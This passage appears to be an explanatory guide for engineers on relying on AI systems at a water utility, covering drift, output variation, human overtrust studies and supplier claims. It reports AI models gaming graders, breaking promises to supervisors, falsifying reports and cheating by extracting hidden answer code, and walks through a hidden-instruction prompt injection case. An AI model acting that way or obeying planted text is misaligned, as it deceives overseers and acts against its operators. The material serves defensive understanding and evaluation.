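
A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. A simple over-temperature trip at 90 °C shares no training data with the classifier. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend teaching staff to test AI output against alternative sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. The technician's handheld meter is also independent, as long as nobody uses the same classifier to interpret its readings.

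### Drift and supplier updates

Engineers know roughly how fast a bearing wears out. A classifier can lose accuracy even when its weights haven't changed since delivery, because the plant around it has changed. This is called drift, which CISA and ASD's ACSC describe as a loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data unlike its original training data. They also warn that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance.

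Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time, so it makes about 10 errors a week across 200 pumps. The utility then fits variable-speed drives to 50 of the pumps to save energy, and the classifier is right only 70% of the time on those. It now makes 7.5 errors a week on the 150 unchanged pumps and 15 on the other 50, for a total of 22.5. The errors have more than doubled, although nobody has changed the classifier and it reports no fault. The project engineer who ordered the drives may not know the classifier exists.

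Drift can also build up slowly, for instance as sensors age or the crew replaces old impellers with a newer design. The agencies suggest monitoring a predictive-maintenance system with statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine is going out of tolerance. They give the example of checking the system's predictions of equipment downtime for outliers. This would quickly catch a classifier that flagged 60 pumps in one week, but could easily miss one that flagged the usual number of pumps and picked the wrong ones. To catch that error, someone has to compare the labels with the actual condition of the pumps, including some with green lights.

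The supplier can also change the system while the plant stays the same, especially if the model runs on the supplier's own servers. The agencies advise owners to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose what AI features a product has, where its models are hosted, and any signs that the AI can give improper advice. Owners should also keep control over when to turn AI features off. The agencies' list doesn't explicitly include a right to notice of every model update, and the utility would be wise to add one.

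Suppliers usually describe updates as improvements, but an update that improves a system on average can still make it worse at some tasks. Gans assumes this never happens, in order to study how slowly users discover what has improved. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) explains that fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, alters the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. Lin therefore advises testing for losses as well as gains. An update that raises average accuracy from 95% to 96% could still make the classifier worse on the utility's 40 unusual pumps. The utility can check by rerunning a fixed set of its own past cases, with known outcomes, after each update.

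### Random variation in LLM output

Engineers expect the same input to give the same output. A classifier normally behaves this way, but an LLM agent often doesn't, because an LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule, called the decoding policy, chooses one.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws one at random, and a higher temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different word in the first line of a work order can change everything after it.

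A single successful test is weak evidence when the output varies. Suppose that, for one request, the agent omits the step of isolating the pump from its power supply in 2% of the work orders it drafts. An engineer who runs the request once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who runs it ten times still has about an 82% chance. The engineer would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. An engineer learns far more about a relay by testing it once and finding that it closes.

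Switching to greedy decoding removes this source of variation and makes faults easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the output right. If the most probable work order omits the isolation step, the agent will omit it every time. Greedy decoding also doesn't ensure that similar requests get similar answers. Gans notes that small changes in a prompt's wording, length or formatting can turn a good result into a bad one. Two requests that a planner considers identical may differ in the date or the order of the sensor readings.

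Another common remedy is to run the request several times and keep the majority answer. This works well against occasional errors, but it fails when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Every run draws on the same probabilities, so adding runs makes the wrong answer more likely to be selected.

### Instructions hidden in data

In an ordinary controller, the program and the sensor readings are separate. A reading of 400 °C may trip the motor, but it can't change the rule for tripping. Software developers have learned to protect this separation. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the server runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately.

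An LLM does not keep instructions separate from data. Lin describes how a product combines the user's request, retrieved documents and results from software tools into a single context, the text that the model processes. The model computes its next token from all of this text, and the surrounding software may then run the output as a command. A sentence in a document can therefore work as an instruction, even if the person running the system never meant it to. Deliberately planting such a sentence is called prompt injection, which CISA and ASD's ACSC name as a cybersecurity risk specific to AI.

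Suppose the utility's agent reads contractors' inspection reports before it drafts work orders. Someone adds an instruction to a report, in white text on a white page, to close all open orders for one pump station. A planner who opens the report won't see the instruction, but the agent may follow it and close the orders.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a technician writes in the maintenance log, "Ignore vibration alarms here until the sensor is replaced." Any colleague would understand that the note applies to one pump, and only until the repair. The agent may apply it to the whole station, or still be applying it a year later. A virus scanner would not flag the note, because it contains no malicious code, and it was correct when the technician wrote it.

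Developers make such attacks less likely to work by training models to prioritize the operator's instructions and by marking retrieved documents as data. But the marks are just more text in the same context, and the model's tendency to respect them is itself learned, with gaps that may be as hard to find as any others. Ordinary software outside the model provides more dependable protection. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to close work orders can't close them, even if an inspection report contains an instruction to do so.

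The pump classifier takes numbers as input, so nobody can attack it with text. Someone who tampers with the sensor data could still change the labels it assigns. The agencies advise owners to plan for altered inputs and corrupted training data.

### Passing the test for the wrong reason

A valve that closes within two seconds at full pressure during an acceptance test will probably do so in service. The test is informative because the valve cannot change its behaviour when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently during official emissions tests, but only because engineers had deliberately written software that detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly until it ended.

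Training can produce a similar result by accident, because it adjusts a system's weights to raise its score. Any behaviour that raises the score becomes more likely, whether or not the designers wanted it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls two well-known examples. A game-playing program was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, which was easier than recognising the disease.

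The pump classifier could have the same defect. Perhaps the supplier's customers attached a special data logger whenever a technician suspected a fault. Most recordings of faulty pumps would then come from that logger, and the classifier could score well by recognising the logger's electrical noise. A test on other recordings from the same customers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut would work there too. At the utility, which has no such loggers, the classifier would label nearly every pump healthy.

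Language models can learn a more general shortcut. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research study a shortcut they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms some representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards. They say a model's behaviour depends on a belief about the grader if changing the model's information about the grader changes what it does.

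Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style:

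grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style and the authority opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the authority prefers it

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority. The researchers didn't describe the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test. To check the method, they trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please.

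They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. Later versions followed the grader more, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

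| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the training run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the training run | 87% | 9% |

The late version would have tested as more honest than the early one under a grader that seemed to reward honesty. A second test, in which the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

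These percentages can't tell engineers how often a commercial agent breaks promises, because the versions of o3 had received no safety training, the model dates from 2025, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The finding is more useful for interpreting tests. A good score shows that a model behaves well when it acts as though that test's grader were watching, so the utility would have to find out separately what the agent does at 3 a.m. when nobody is reviewing its work.

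The grader can also be a person. If the supplier trains the agent on whether planners approve its draft work orders, training will reward drafts that planners approve. Planners with two minutes per order will approve some drafts that only look right, so the agent could become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

Asking the agent how it would behave is not a reliable alternative to testing it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes simulated reruns of a cybersecurity test that had gone wrong. In these reruns, AI models often carried out attacks that they said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

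### "Autocomplete" and "digital colleague"

Few engineers have time to keep all this in mind, and many settle for a slogan. At the utility, one engineer calls the LLM agent "autocomplete" and ignores it, while another calls it a "digital colleague" and lets it work unsupervised. Lin calls such slogans folk theories, meaning informal explanations that start from something true and stretch it too far. Lin's diagnostic table matches six of these misconceptions with the four distinctions they blur.

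Calling an AI system "autocomplete" blurs the distinction between how developers train a model and the product a customer uses. Training begins with predicting the next token, but the finished product adds further training, software tools, retrieved documents and filters, which can matter as much as the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

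The people who work with a model are part of the deployed system too. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians without it, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial using the same cases, the physician and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. Physicians then scored 82–85%, compared with 75% using conventional resources. An engineer who has tried the agent's underlying model in a chat window has therefore not tested the agent, let alone the agent together with a busy planner.

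Lin also distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any one sample of its output. An engineer who tries an LLM once and gets a bland answer has seen one sample, under one prompt and one decoding setting, and so has a colleague who saw it solve a difficult problem. Lin recommends varying the prompts and settings, and recording which ones an evaluation used.

Thinking of an AI system as a colleague is most misleading when it comes to memory. Lin distinguishes three kinds. Parametric memory is what the model retains from training in its weights, which stay fixed during use. Contextual memory is the text in the current context, including the conversation so far. External memory is information the product stores elsewhere, such as in logs, user profiles and document collections, and copies into the context when it seems relevant.

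Suppose the planner tells the agent on Monday that pump 117 now has ceramic bearings. The agent drafts the next order correctly, and the planner concludes that it has learned. But the information is only in the context of that conversation, so the agent won't have it in a new conversation on Friday unless the product saved it to external memory. A saved note can also be wrong, and the error may then recur in one work order after another until someone finds and deletes the note. The integrator needs to know whether a given fact is in the model's weights, the context or external memory, and who can correct it.

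Finally, Lin separates competence at a task from agency, which includes having intentions and beliefs. The term "digital colleague" implies both. People expect a colleague who writes good work orders to notice when something seems wrong, and to feel responsible if a pump floods a street. Good work orders from an AI system are evidence only that it can write work orders. The system also cannot take the blame for mistakes. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible.

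Lin goes further and states that current models lack unified beliefs or intentions, but accepts such words for carefully specified functional roles. Højmark and colleagues, who write about a model's beliefs throughout, come close to that use because they define beliefs only by how behaviour changes. An engineer can see that a model's behaviour may depend on who seems to be grading it without settling what the model really believes.

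Lin's paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't test whether people who learn these distinctions rely on LLMs more wisely. Engineers can use the distinctions right away to ask better questions of a supplier or their own team. The table below offers similar questions about the habits engineers bring from other components.

| Habit | Where it fails | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A part that works at its test points works between them | Errors collect where training data is thin | Which of our pumps are least like those in the training data, and how did the system do on them? |
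| Two units are safer than one | Copies of one model make the same mistakes | What evidence does the second check use that the first does not? |
| A component stays as delivered | The plant drifts away from the training data, or the supplier changes the model | What has changed since we last compared the outputs with the real condition of the pumps? |
| The same input gives the same output | An LLM's output is one draw from many possible ones | How many times did we run each case, and what was the worst result? |
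| Data cannot give commands | An LLM processes instructions and documents as one text | Who can write text that the agent reads, and what could the agent do if it followed that text? |
| Passing the test shows that the part does its job | Training rewards whatever scores well | What shortcut could have earned this score, and have we tested where the shortcut doesn't work? |

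## Whether understanding how AI works reduces overtrust

To help its planners accept fewer wrong labels, the water utility could give them a lecture on neural networks or tell them which pumps the classifier tends to get wrong. Experiments on learned systems offer little support for the lecture and rather more for naming the pumps. Engineers might expect the lecture to work because they usually assume that people who understand a machine will operate it more safely. There is some evidence for this with conventional machines. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood how the system worked were better at overriding it in unsafe situations than drivers who knew only the controls.

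### Three kinds of mental model

In research on music recommendation, Todd Kulesza and colleagues distinguished functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which cover how it works inside. A planner with a functional model knows where the pump labels appear and how to ask the agent for a draft work order. A structural model might include the fact that an LLM generates text one token at a time. The researchers found that explaining how a recommender worked gave people a more accurate picture of it and made them more satisfied with its suggestions, but satisfied users don't necessarily catch more errors.

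A person can also have a mental model of where a system fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for what separates the inputs a system gets right from those it gets wrong. A planner who knows that the classifier often mislabels variable-speed pumps knows part of its error boundary, even if they don't know what a model weight is.

| Mental model | What a planner might know about the classifier | What the planner can do with it |
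|---|---|---|
| Functional | A red light means that a fault is developing | Read the output |
| Structural | It learned from recordings of other utilities' pumps | Guess what might confuse it |
| Where it fails | It is wrong on 30% of variable-speed pumps and 5% of the rest | Decide which labels to check |

These kinds of knowledge overlap. An engineer who learns that the training data contained few variable-speed pumps can work out that the classifier may do badly on them. But that conclusion depends on a fact about this classifier's data that a general lecture on how classifiers learn would not include.

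Engineers can often predict how a simpler machine will fail from how it works. An engineer who knows that a float switch rises with the water can see that debris might jam it. But a learned system's weak spots depend mostly on gaps in its training data, as in Gans's model, and nobody can find those gaps just by knowing how training works in general.

### The cover-letter experiment

Rismani and colleagues tested whether a structural model makes people better at catching errors. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter for a customer service job with an AI writing assistant. The participants had all written cover letters before and used English every day, but said they knew little about such assistants. When they pressed Tab, the assistant showed up to five suggestions for continuing the text, generated by an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. The researchers had the model rewrite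 two of every five suggestions to include a spelling or grammar mistake. They chose these mistakes because people can easily recognise and fix them, and rarely disagree about them.

Before writing, 24 participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other 24 watched a nine-minute video with the same material plus an explanation of how the assistant worked. The explanation covered how a language model continued the text in the editor, how the platform filtered the results, and how instructions typed into a separate box changed the suggestions. In a quiz afterwards, 79% of the people who had watched the longer video knew that the platform filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the other group.

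The researchers expected the structural group, which had watched the longer video, to write cleaner letters, but Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, found more errors per word in its letters than in the functional group's. The two groups' averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.67). If the error rates in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random letter from the structural group would have a higher error rate than a random letter from the functional group about 68% of the time.

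The logs of accepted suggestions showed the same pattern. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of video had no effect.

| | Functional video | Structural video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
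| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |

Two in five suggestions contained a mistake, so people who ignored mistakes would have had errors in about 40% of the suggestions they accepted. Both groups had a much lower error rate than that, so the structural group was still checking, but less well. The groups accepted similar shares of the suggestions and edited them about equally. Raters found no difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

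Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have led to overtrust by making the assistant seem more competent. The higher ratings for ease of use fit this idea, although that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Other evidence fits it less well, since all the participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and both groups gave average ratings near 2 out of 5 when asked whether the suggestions were error-free. The structural group may instead have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to their spelling, which the researchers also consider possible.

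There are several reasons not to read too much into this result:

- The comparison of Grammarly scores was planned, but the counts of accepted faulty suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons.
- The functional group happened to include 16 native English speakers and the structural group only 10. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in faulty suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073).
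- The structural video was more than twice as long, so its viewers may have been more tired or less attentive when they began to write.
- In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted, but only 11% of those that the structural group accepted.

The pilot was far too small to be conclusive, but it led the researchers to expect a large benefit from the structural video. The main experiment then found harm, so a third experiment could easily find neither benefit nor harm.

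For engineers, the content of the video matters even more than these statistical problems, because it explained the mechanism but not where the suggestions would go wrong. The mistakes came from an extra step the researchers had added, not from the mechanism the video described. Knowing that a language model continues text in a likely way gives no reason to expect misspellings, because misspellings are unlikely. Viewers who heard that the platform filtered its suggestions might even have assumed that it had removed the bad ones.

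The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a general explanation of how the AI works does not make novices check better, and weak evidence that it makes them check worse. It did not test a structural explanation that also points out the failures. The participants were writing practice letters to a fictional company, so the experiment also does not show what an engineer would do when a mistake could flood a street.

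*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which some users of a natural-language system read about how it processed their requests, while others read how previous users had worded successful requests. The second group revised their requests more and completed more tasks. Neither explanation did much to improve users' mental models of the system as a whole.

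### Learning an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues studied whether people can learn where a system fails, and what makes this easier. They paid online workers to play a game set on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective, and the player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, since at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents).

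The players could not judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random. They could do well only by noticing which objects Marvin got wrong. Expertise could not help them, so differences in score mostly reflected how well they had learned Marvin's error boundary.

The researchers wrote each boundary as a logical formula and varied its complexity. With a simple boundary, Marvin was wrong about objects that were red and square. With a more complex boundary, it was wrong about objects that were either red and square or small and circular. Players earned more with the simple boundary, and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

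One player's record shows how the player gradually learned that Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player started overriding Marvin on those, but was then surprised to lose money on small blue circles. The player didn't override Marvin on small circles of every colour until after about 45 rounds.

The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin's errors followed the formula. In some versions, Marvin was always right about objects that didn't fit the formula and wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of those that did. Players gradually learned these boundaries, although less consistent errors made learning harder. In the most difficult version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fit the formula and 15% of those that didn't. Players barely improved, and the share who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

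The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin was always right outside the formula, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents each time. With a 15% error rate, accepting it earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) and occasionally lost 16 cents. Players who always pressed "compute" gave up very little, so some may have understood the boundary well and still preferred to be safe.

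Real error boundaries are often less clear than any of these. Suppose the game's stakes applied to the utility's pumps, with the classifier's error rates of 5% for ordinary pumps and 30% for variable-speed pumps. Accepting a label would earn an average of 3 cents for an ordinary pump and lose an average of 2 cents for a variable-speed one. The planner should therefore accept the ordinary labels and check the variable-speed ones, even though most of the variable-speed labels are right.

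A planner would have trouble learning this from experience. If the crew opens ten pumps of each type, it will find, on average, three wrong labels among the variable-speed pumps and 0.5 among the others. But about one time in ten, it will find no more errors among the variable-speed pumps than among the others. The planner also gets less feedback than the players did, because the crew rarely opens a pump with a green light. An integrator with a year of records from the whole utility could find the pattern and tell the planner.

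Nobody told the players Marvin's error boundary, so the experiment shows that people can use this knowledge once they have it, but not that instruction is a good way to provide it. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not making an effort. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gives more direct evidence on the effect of telling users how well an AI system performs on particular subgroups of cases, much like a note that the classifier struggles with variable-speed pumps. In experiments with 225 people who judged reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, such descriptions could improve the accuracy of people and the AI working together. They helped people notice the system's failures and rely on it more where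 it was stronger.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that developers may get better results from a slightly less accurate system if its errors are simple and consistent enough for users to learn. They cite their earlier finding that a more accurate update can make users and the system perform worse together if it introduces errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. If an update to the classifier fixed its errors on variable-speed pumps but added a few on constant-speed ones, the planner would keep checking the wrong pumps until someone explained the change.

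### What people expect an AI system to get right

Most users never receive a description of a system's failures, so they guess where it will fail from the outputs they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Online participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and then said whether this changed their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from mathematics to law. The final dataset contained 18,972 such judgements.

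For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change what people expected of the other. When expectations did change, they changed in consistent ways that a small language model could learn to predict. Vafa and colleagues call this pattern the human generalization function, and point out that it affects how well a model performs in practice. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, but users choose questions that they expect the model to answer correctly. Its accuracy in use is therefore

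accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. A better model gets more questions right, but it may also encourage users to ask questions it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people consider easier. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three types. The user soon sees the first model's limits and gives it only the arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. After watching the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user gives it all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 single-variable ones wrong.

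The better model for the user depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 4 cents and a wrong one costs 1 cent, the user earns $7 with the stronger model and $4 with the weaker one. With the 16-cent penalty from Bansal's game, the user still earns $4 with the weaker model but loses $8 with the stronger one.

Using the survey data, Vafa and colleagues estimated how well real models would perform if people chose their tasks this way. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did serious harm, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse because a few good answers had made people too confident in them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison used predicted choices rather than observations of people using the models at work. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model. The planner at the utility could see the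 agent explain cavitation perfectly and conclude that it can be trusted to set a pump's speed.

Kelly et al. (2023) looked at a similar problem in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Its simplest form gives each test-taker an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

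The probability of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, and about 88% if ability is two units higher. More elaborate versions give each test-taker several abilities, so someone can be good at arithmetic but poor at geography. Researchers can fit the same equations to people's predictions of an AI system's answers, which shows what abilities people think it has.

In Seymour and colleagues' summary, participants tended to overestimate AI agents compared with themselves. They also treated an agent as having one general intelligence, even when they had seen evidence that its ability varied by subject. Kelly et al. point out that an AI system can have blind spots even if it performs as well as or better than a person overall. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that a general-purpose model can create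 an illusion of universal competence for much the same reason.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Vafa and colleagues. If people believed that AI has a single general ability, each answer they saw should have changed their expectations for every other question at least slightly. But for most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. Perhaps people start with a general impression of how clever AI is and revise it only when a new question looks closely related to one they have seen. If so, one bad answer about pumps would make the planner warier of the agent's advice on pumps, but not of its advice on electrical work.

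People can also misjudge a single answer because it is well written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compares a model's confidence in its answers with that of people who read its explanations. The model's confidence generally matched the accuracy of its answers more closely than the readers' confidence did. Longer explanations also made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate.

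Using ratings they had already collected, the researchers then tested the effect of matching each explanation's wording to the model's confidence, so that an uncertain answer sounded uncertain. With all three LLMs, this brought readers' confidence much closer to the model's actual accuracy and made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers had learned nothing about how LLMs work, but the wording gave them some information about whether each answer was likely to be wrong. The result shows what such a system could achieve rather than how one performed in use.

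People also form their own theories of how a system works. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a web browser. The participants had used other AI assistants, and nearly all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote long prompts because they expected more detailed answers, while others wrote short ones because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Many expected a repeated question to get the same answer unless the sources had changed.

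Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants saw little need to check them. When they did check an answer, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so the check was not independent.

### People who already know something about AI

If understanding AI protects people from overtrust, people who know more about AI should rely on it more sensibly. The largest study of this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After each answer, most participants received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

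Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score from 0 to 1. People with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. This rose to 25% for people with higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They argue that people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while those who know more recognise its limits.

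The figures support this idea only loosely because they count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 25% therefore includes people who sensibly accepted a correction. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that the most knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice.

It is also unclear how much knowledge is risky. In the raw averages, people changed their answers most often at a score of about 0.2, which is close to the average. But the equation fitted to the data peaks at about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Very few people had high scores, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 got both of the survey's knowledge questions right.

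Another of their results is better evidence of whether people could tell good advice from bad. When people who had done badly in the practice rounds changed their answer, those with little AI background ended up with the right one only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at choosing which advice to follow, not just more or less willing to follow it.

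In a later comparison, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public and also knew more about AI. But *What is Human in Judgment?* found that AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to, so the cadets' knowledge of AI does not clearly explain why they did better.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to information about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public's figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Asking how thoroughly a system has been tested is a good habit for an engineer, but it could not help the cadets here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

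*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) examined how accurately people judge their own work when they use AI. In the study, 246 people could use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

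This correlation doesn't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence. The literacy questionnaire asked people to rate their own abilities, so someone who overrates themselves in general would report high literacy and also expect a high score. The two would then be correlated even if learning about AI had no effect on anyone's judgement.

The same problem affects any study that compares people by what they already know. People with more AI background may also differ in education, confidence or skill at the task. They may also have become familiar with AI because they rely on it heavily. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, for example, people who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities. Good estimates may have helped them win, winning may have improved their estimates, or longer or more careful play could have produced both. To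 separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign what people learn, as Rismani and colleagues did.

### Which knowledge has support

Knowing where a system fails has the best support as a way to reduce overtrust. Bansal's players earned more when they could learn where the system failed, and descriptions of a system's weak spots could help people decide when to rely on it. Readers also did better when explanations were worded to match the model's confidence, so that they could see which answers were doubtful. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* also concludes that people need to study a system's behaviour, because understanding the technology is not enough.

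I think this support is moderate at best. It comes mainly from short tasks with online participants, and much of it from systems whose errors followed a pattern that someone had designed or already measured. A deployed system's errors may follow no simple pattern, or one that changes after an update.

The evidence for structural knowledge is weaker. No experiment here shows that a general explanation of how AI works makes people accept fewer wrong outputs, and in the most direct test, it made novices accept more. Functional knowledge is clearly necessary, but both groups in the cover-letter experiment had it and still let mistakes through.

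Few of the participants in these studies were engineers. The West Point cadets probably come closest, since 59% were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but they were identifying aircraft from pictures. Engineers may get more from structural knowledge than novices do because they can use it to design a test. An integrator who knows that classifiers do badly on unfamiliar inputs can ask which pumps were missing from the training data, measure the error rate on those pumps and give the planner the result. None of these studies tested whether engineers do this. Even if they do, the planner would need only the list of pumps to check and would not have to understand the theory behind it.

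## Judging a supplier's accuracy claims

Suppose the brochure for the pump classifier gives its accuracy as 95%. That figure is the share of right answers on one set of recordings, and it may be a poor guide to accuracy on the utility's own 200 pumps. The integrator should ask the supplier what it tested, on whose data, under which conditions, with which version and against what baseline, and can then test the classifier on recordings from those pumps.

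### Five questions for the supplier

"Accurate" could mean that each weekly label was right, or that the classifier flagged a failing pump at some point before it broke down. A warning an hour before a bearing seizes counts as a success under the second definition, although the crew can do nothing with it. A claim about pumps therefore needs a stated lead time, like the 30 days required of the generator system in the example from CISA and ASD's ACSC.

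An average over different tasks can also mislead. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published about its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), so none of these figures is a good guide to the others.

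The accuracy figure also depends on whose data the supplier used. If the supplier shuffled all its weekly recordings and held back one in five for testing, nearly every pump in the test would also be in the training data, with almost identical recordings from a week earlier or later. The classifier could then score well by recognising individual pumps. A fairer test holds back whole sites, because the utility's pump stations will also be new to the classifier.

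Test conditions include who ran the test and what counted as passing. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The summary may still be accurate, but a buyer should ask whether a supplier's "independent" test came with similar terms.

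The version matters because the supplier may no longer sell the system it tested. For an LLM agent, the integrator needs the name and version of the underlying model and a description of the tools and instructions it uses. For the classifier, the alarm threshold counts as part of the version. A supplier can truthfully quote a high catch rate at a low threshold and a low false-alarm rate at a high one, even if no single setting achieves both.

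The integrator should ask how much better the system is than a simple alternative, because even a useless alternative can look very accurate when faults are rare.

### Accuracy when faults are rare

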